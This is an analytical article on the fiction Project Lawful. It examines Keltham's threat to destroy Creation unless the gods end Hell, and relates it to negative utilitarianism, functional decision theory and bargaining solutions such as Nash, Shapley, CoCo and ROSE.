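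| Ask mortals who have become gods | They would object to destruction | Keltham might move if other tests agreed |
| Ask souls in the good afterlives whether they would leave for other universes | Nearly all would stay | Carissa would rethink part of her case if they wanted to go |
| Offer a lottery: 10,000 gold pieces or being fed to soul-eating daemons | Almost nobody would play for selfish reasons | It might show Keltham what he is risking for others |
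| Promise a slave a place in Elysium and read their mind as they decide whether to live | The slave would choose to live | If greater intelligence made them choose Elysium, Carissa's point would weaken |

Keltham is reluctant to try the first test because, if they are living in a story, reading a paving stone's mind could make a lifetime of suffering real. He never looked at Hell again for the same reason. Carissa thinks this possibility should hardly affect their plans, because a world where trillions of people are real matters so much more. Keltham says they would need to know how much realness each kind of world has, as well as how many people are in it.

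Keltham would ask the souls in the afterlives to assume that he is right about other universes, and then to say whether they would want to leave with their families and how small the risk of ending up somewhere worse than Hell would have to be. This is better than a yes-or-no question because it would show how much risk they would accept. But Carissa rejects his account of what happens after death, and some of the souls might too.

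Carissa says Keltham is entering everyone in Creation in a lottery that almost none of them would accept. He replies that people might refuse only because they didn't understand continuation, or because evolution had left them unable to take any afterlife seriously. An ordinary refusal is therefore hard to count against him, so he would rather test volunteers after raising their intelligence. Even that might not settle the matter, since he suspects their answers could depend on whether he or Carissa guided them through the change.

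Carissa predicts that wiser people would disagree about whether to destroy a Creation with Hell in it. Keltham says this might not change his mind, because he thinks the people in Hell have a kind of veto. But if a large majority of Creation's people turned out to think like Carissa, he would accept that only Hell could justify destroying Creation, and perhaps not even Hell.

### Painless destruction in moral philosophy

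Philosophers have debated a similar case since the 1950s. Strict negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) responded to Karl Popper, who had proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly. He objected that a negative utilitarian ruler ought to use it, since people who go on living are bound to suffer at least a little.

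The objection has remained popular, often with people who prefer traditional utilitarianism, which aims to maximize happiness minus suffering. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that their own theory has the same problem. If someone could kill everyone in a paradise and replace them with slightly happier beings, a traditional utilitarian should approve. The theory even recommends some killings that negative utilitarianism forbids, such as when the replacements would suffer more than the people they replaced but have enough extra happiness to make up for it. Knutsson concludes that arguments of this kind are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism.

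Keltham is willing to use a weapon like the ruler's, but for different reasons. A strict negative utilitarian would destroy even a paradise to prevent its people's occasional mild pains. Keltham would spare that paradise, and he would also spare Creation if the gods changed it enough.

Because he cares about consent, what the victims want also matters to him. He might relent if the paving stones preferred to stay, whereas a strict negative utilitarian would count only their pain. But his concern for consent can also lead him to condemn a world with little pain, as when he considers destroying Heaven if it turns people into cheerful creatures without warning them.

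In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism so that it no longer requires anyone to end all sentient life. The revised theory tries to reduce the frustration of needs, and the abstract reproduced in *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry* names two of them: the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy dwarfed. If helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, a verdict must wait for a fuller ethical analysis. Keltham's plan is such a case, because it would help the damned but frustrate the needs of everyone who wants to go on living in Creation.

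Smart's ruler ends suffering by killing everyone, but Keltham expects the people he kills to wake up somewhere better. In Carissa's view, the people who wake up would be copies and the originals would still be dead, so his plan resembles Knutsson's replacement cases. She would refuse to replace a contented population with a happier one, because she thinks it is extremely wrong to kill people who like their lives. She would accept a substantial risk of destroying Creation to end Hell, but she doesn't think anything else is worth destroying it for.

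## Is the demand a threat? Bargaining with the gods

Carissa and Keltham argue about whether he should destroy Creation. The gods have to decide whether to give him anything to stop him. They don't give in to threats, so their answer depends on whether he would destroy Creation for his own reasons if they gave him nothing, which would make it his best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA).

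The invented values below illustrate the difference between Keltham and an extorter who wants the same reforms but slightly prefers the present Creation to none.

| Outcome | Keltham | Extorter | Pharasma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation stays as it is | −10 | +1 | 10 |
| Creation ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Creation continues, reformed | +5 | +5 | 8 |

If Pharasma refuses Keltham, he destroys Creation, because that gives him 0 and leaving it as it is gives him −10. She also gets 0. If she agrees to the reforms, she gets 8 and he gets 5, so both gain from the deal. If she refuses the extorter, he leaves Creation alone, because that gives him 1 and destroying it gives him 0. She keeps her 10, whereas agreeing would have left her with 8.

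The extorter could try to bind himself in advance to destroy Creation if his demand is refused. The gods would refuse anyway, because giving in would give anyone able to bind himself like this a reason to do it. If everyone knows that the gods never give in, the extorter only lowers his own payoff from 1 to 0 by binding himself.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend a similar policy in their 2017 paper on functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including inside other people's predictions of the agent. In one example, a blackmailer who predicts people perfectly sends letters only to those who will pay. Anyone who gets a letter could avoid a large loss by paying, but people who would refuse never get one.

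Extortion can work in John Nash's 1953 bargaining model. Two people each choose a threat, which they must carry out if they fail to agree. They then settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what they would get if both threats were carried out. Suppose the extorter threatens to destroy Creation and Pharasma makes no threat. Failure would leave both at 0, so reform scores 5 × 8 = 40 and the status quo scores 1 × 10 = 10. They therefore settle on reform, and the extorter gets 5 instead of 1 by threatening something he does not want to do. The gods instead measure gains from what would happen if each party acted for its own reasons. The extorter would then leave Creation alone, so Pharasma has no reason to agree to reform.

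The same test works for Osirion's ultimatum to Cheliax. If the Pharaoh and Keltham would destroy Cheliax even if they could not send an envoy, the treaty gives the queen a chance to save it. If they would leave Cheliax alone in that case, the ultimatum's only purpose is to frighten her.

Keltham tries to meet this standard in *the meeting of their minds*. He plans as if Pharasma will refuse everything, and asks only which versions of Creation he would then destroy. When Carissa warns that he may lose everything by asking for too much, he says a sign that Pharasma might refuse should not change his demands. If it did, he would be choosing them for their effect on her.

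### Why Keltham has to keep his pain

The gods also care how someone came to prefer destruction. The extorter could edit his own mind so that destroying Creation bothered him less. If this raised the value of destruction from 0 to 3, he would really prefer it to the status quo, which he values at 1, and a god who looked only at his present preferences would have to bargain. But by his original values, the edit gets him 5 if the gods give in and 0 if they don't, while leaving his mind alone gets him 1. He would make the edit only to influence the gods, so it is a threat, which his future self would carry out.

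Keltham already preferred an end to Creation, but the thought of killing everyone he had met still hurt. He meant to go ahead even without dulling that pain, but his original self might have flinched at the last moment. He might also have wanted to dull it because he believed, deep down, that Pharasma would yield to a Keltham who no longer flinched, and that he would then never have to destroy Creation. Pharasma might see that motive in a mind as muddled as his.

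A coherent agent, whose choices all serve one consistent set of preferences, would not face this temptation. Imagining a bad outcome does it no extra harm, so it gets no relief from caring less. Caring less could also do harm, because there is a small chance that Creation is not what it seems, and a Keltham who minded destruction less might go ahead where the present one would stop. By his present values, this is an expected loss with nothing to offset it. If a coherent agent would benefit from predictably doing something, it can just do it, without first changing what it wants.

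Keltham has not dwelt on the killing, but he has left his feelings about it intact for the final decision. With his wisdom magically raised, he can think about the deaths without triggering those feelings, and he is no longer in pain. He plans to bring the painful thoughts back before he touches the Starstone. He could also imitate the happier person he might have become by growing up more slowly, but he worries that this person would be too different from the Keltham who first chose to destroy the world. Carissa, who has no such constraint, gets rid of her own anguish at the start of the same conversation because it does not help her save anyone.

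### Threats through other people

A god who wants Hell closed but would never destroy Creation could look for a mortal who might destroy it, and help him, expecting Pharasma to give in. The mortal's preference would be genuine, but the god would be using him just as the extorter uses his edited self. The characters call this a threat by proxy. If Pharasma gave in, every god would have a reason to recruit such mortals.

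This is a problem for Nethys, a god who sees other possible worlds and wants Keltham to succeed. If Nethys makes the destruction of Creation more likely in order to profit from Pharasma's fear, he gives her a reason to ignore Keltham, so he must avoid causing Keltham's success himself.

Carissa uses this to rule out her suspicion that Nethys's faction dropped Keltham beside her at the Worldwound. His treatment in Cheliax made him more willing to destroy the universe, so the faction should have chosen somewhere that would not have that effect. She concludes that someone else picked the spot, and she wants to know whether they meant it as a threat. Keltham would presumably act the same either way, but Pharasma might respond differently to a threat.

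Nethys also influences events through the story's readers, whose attention makes events more real, according to a footnote in Glowfic Wiki. He arranges for another character to think something that will interest them, but only if events follow one of four scenarios. This makes the outcomes he prefers more real. It is hard to say whether a ban on threats by proxy should cover this, because Nethys is still promoting an outcome, but drawing readers to it need not make Keltham more willing to kill.

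Carissa's help was risky for the same reason. Keltham wanted Wishes from her and the use of her headband. Snack Service, an agent of Nethys's faction, seemed to expect that Pharasma would give up Hell to save Creation. If Carissa knew the plan and helped because she expected this too, Pharasma could see that Keltham was relying on help from someone who expected her to give in. So he wanted to secure Carissa's help before she learned the plan, but he also felt that he owed her a warning, and she worked out the plan too soon. He tried to plan as if Snack Service did not exist.

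They apply the same reasoning to Carissa's family, whom Keltham wants to put on the ark in Elysium. She suggests saving four random people instead, because she fears he will find it easier to destroy Creation once the people he cares about are safe. When she considered destroying Cheliax to gain a month, she decided not to get anyone she loved out first.

Keltham answers that she may bind herself this way but should not try to bind him. If she leaves her family in danger to influence him, she is making his outcome worse to change his decision, and he should not let that change it. He might leave them behind to keep the peace, but he would then ignore the effect on his decision. He also doubts that she has the right to choose for them.

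In his answer, Keltham treats the rescue as the baseline, so cancelling it counts as pressure. Carissa could reply that he created the danger and she only wants him to face the same loss as everyone else. She drops the objection after he tells her that she will not be on the ark, and that she has always felt to him like the most real thing in Golarion.

### How much should he ask for?

Even when both sides prefer a deal to no deal, they have to divide the gains. Keltham doesn't want to calculate the worst Creation he could tolerate, because Pharasma could then offer him exactly that and keep nearly all the gains for herself.

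Dath ilan has a rule for responding to unfair offers in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes a division of 10 points, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose that 5 each is fair. If the proposer offers 4, the other player accepts with probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps 6 if the offer is accepted, so on average he gets just under 6 × 5/6 = 5 points, which is less than he would get from a fair offer. In general, a player offered *x* points, with *x* below 5, accepts with probability just under 5/(10 − *x*). This is about 71% for an offer of 3 and about 50% for an offer of 0.01. The proposer therefore can't expect to gain by making an unfair offer, but two players who disagree slightly about what is fair will still usually reach a deal.

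Keltham tells Carissa that her feelings might get him to accept a 4, but not a 0.01. She is horrified that he would destroy a Creation without Hell because he wanted a larger share. Under dath ilan's rule, an offer of 4 would leave slightly more than a one-in-six chance that everyone dies over a single point. Keltham replies that the logic is the same however high the stakes, because someone who accepts tiny shares will never be offered more.

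Keltham's refusal of an offer worth 0.01 to him looks like a threat under the story's own definition, since he would be giving up something he prefers in order to get more. It differs from extortion because it leaves Pharasma no worse off than if they had never spoken. In that case, he would destroy Creation and she would have 0. The extorter wants to push her below the 10 she would otherwise keep. But Keltham's honest preference for destruction only explains why he rejects the present Creation. He needs a separate argument about fairness to justify rejecting a reformed Creation that he prefers to destruction.

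Carissa looks for the smallest change that Keltham would accept. She imagines Pharasma making her the ruler of Hell, predicting with great confidence that the appointment will last a billion years, and changing nothing else. Keltham says this might be enough if Heaven and Hell could then subdue Abaddon and the nearer parts of the Abyss together, or if technology and cooperation could spread from star to star. He is much less willing to accept it if the gods keep holding mortals back. Carissa would refuse to trade with such gods, or would even try to assassinate them, but she would not risk Creation to change their behaviour. The only extra condition she could imagine forgiving is that people in the afterlives be allowed to learn about other universes and leave for them.

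Keltham worries that the gods would base their demands on what she is willing to accept. She has already said that she would give up all life on Golarion to end Hell. If the gods knew he would agree to that, they could demand it, and so get rid of the one place where they cannot foresee what mortals build.

Keltham and Carissa also disagree about why he should get a share at all. Keltham thinks the gods gave a say only to those who could end the world, so they cannot complain when he acquires that power and joins them. Carissa thinks the gods who trapped Rovagug earned their influence by helping. She sees a great difference between offering help on conditions and promising to destroy what others already have. She also denies that he speaks for mortals, because most of Golarion's people do not want to be annihilated, and gods such as Sarenrae have values closer to theirs than he does.

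The Shapley value, a standard way to calculate fair shares, can express both positions. Each party's share is the amount it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. If two people can earn 10 together and nothing apart, each adds 0 by joining first and 10 by joining second, so each gets 5. Keltham's share depends on what the gods have before he joins. If he is simply absent, they already have Creation, and he adds nothing by leaving it standing. If he destroys Creation unless he joins, they have nothing without him, and his share is large.

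### The settlement

As a minor god, Keltham builds his weapons using physics that the other gods do not know. He tells them that destroying the world is his best alternative to an agreement. They agree to shut down Hell, stop holding back mortal technology and make some changes that require little of them and improve mortal life in general. He then puts himself into a long stasis, to see whether the future will feel less alien to him than the present.

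Keltham gets more from the gods than Carissa wanted him to risk Creation for. She had guessed earlier that, if they were living in a story, her role was to stop him from asking for too much and losing everything. The gods could agree partly because the reforms required them to give up little. The Good gods could not have won the same terms themselves, because they preferred a Creation with Hell to no Creation at all.

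Keltham had expected to make binding deals only after becoming a god, when the Lawful gods could read his intentions clearly. He told Carissa that if he could have shown them in advance how everything would go, and they had believed him, they could have moved straight to the agreement.

### Could the rule work outside the story?

In the discussion of *review planecrash*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, readers have questioned whether threats can be separated from attempts to deter them, since each side might see the other's deterrence as a threat. A commenter replies that resisting a threat only means making sure the other player does not expect to get more than a fair share. The commenter argues that if both players do this, neither is extorting the other, even if their standards of fairness differ.

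Suppose Keltham thinks 5 points each is fair, but Pharasma thinks she deserves 6. If she offers him 4, he accepts with probability just under 5/6, so she expects just under 5. If he proposes 5 each, she accepts with probability just under 4/5, so he expects just under 4. Some deals fail, but neither gains by demanding more than the other thinks is fair. The reply is less helpful when they disagree about the starting point. If Pharasma measures gains and losses from Creation as it is now, she may think she owes Keltham nothing, and then she will always reject a proposal that gives him anything.

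The rule also needs a definition of a fair split, and there is no unique mathematical one. Multiplying all of Keltham's values by ten would leave his choices unchanged, but the reforms would then be worth 50 points to him and 8 to Pharasma, so points alone cannot determine what counts as an equal split.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* builds on an argument that the Nash solution, the Shapley value and the CoCo value are special cases of one another. In the games behind these values, each side tries to maximise its own score minus its opponent's, so hurting the opponent is as useful as helping oneself. For two people who can make side payments, CoCo splits the best possible total equally, then takes half of the lead that one of them could force in a fight from the other's share and gives it to that person. In the earlier example, reform gives the extorter and Pharasma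 a total of 13. If he cannot destroy Creation, her lead is 9, so she gets 6.5 + 4.5 = 11 and he gets 2. If he can destroy it, he can cut her lead to 0, and each gets 6.5.

Another LessWrong post introduced the ROSE value as a more threat-resistant solution, and a comment on *review planecrash* connects it with an attempt to predict the story's ending. But ROSE can give several answers to a bargaining problem where CoCo gives only one, so players might threaten each other over which answer to use. Its defenders reply that a player and an opponent can define fairness slightly differently, as long as the player acts so that the opponent gains nothing by being unreasonable. This seems right, but a failed deal would still destroy Creation, even if the opponent had nothing to gain by being unreasonable.

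A harder problem is that Project Lawful makes its gods reason by this decision theory and recognise honest preferences. Suppose Pharasma could not tell Keltham from the extorter. Agreeing would always give her 8. Refusing would give her 10 against an extorter and 0 against Keltham, so she should refuse unless more than one in five of the people making such demands were like him. Giving in would also attract more extorters. An honest party who could not prove its preference would therefore often be refused, just as a liar would, and would then carry out the destruction.

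Something similar happens between Keltham and Carissa at the Doom Base. She disobeys him in a small way to find out how dangerous he is. He fears she will use her stronger headband to wreck his plans, so he asks her to promise not to. Otherwise, he says, he may have to turn her into a statue until he is as intelligent as she is. He means to describe his alternative honestly, but she hears a threat to turn her to stone, perhaps forever. She later explains that people in Golarion do not trust the powerful to describe their own interests truthfully, so they judge such a statement by the action it mentions.

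A defender of the theory could answer that refusing to give in to extorters is useful even when predictions are imperfect, as long as extorters choose their victims partly by guessing who will give in. But a binding bargain requires more accurate knowledge. Carissa admits that as a god she might betray a mortal who mistook an unrelated flash of lightning for her promise of secrecy, if keeping the secret meant the end of the world. Keltham therefore proposes that they base their own agreement on what each can see in the other's mind, and says he must be ready to take away her power to stop him if he predicts she will break it.
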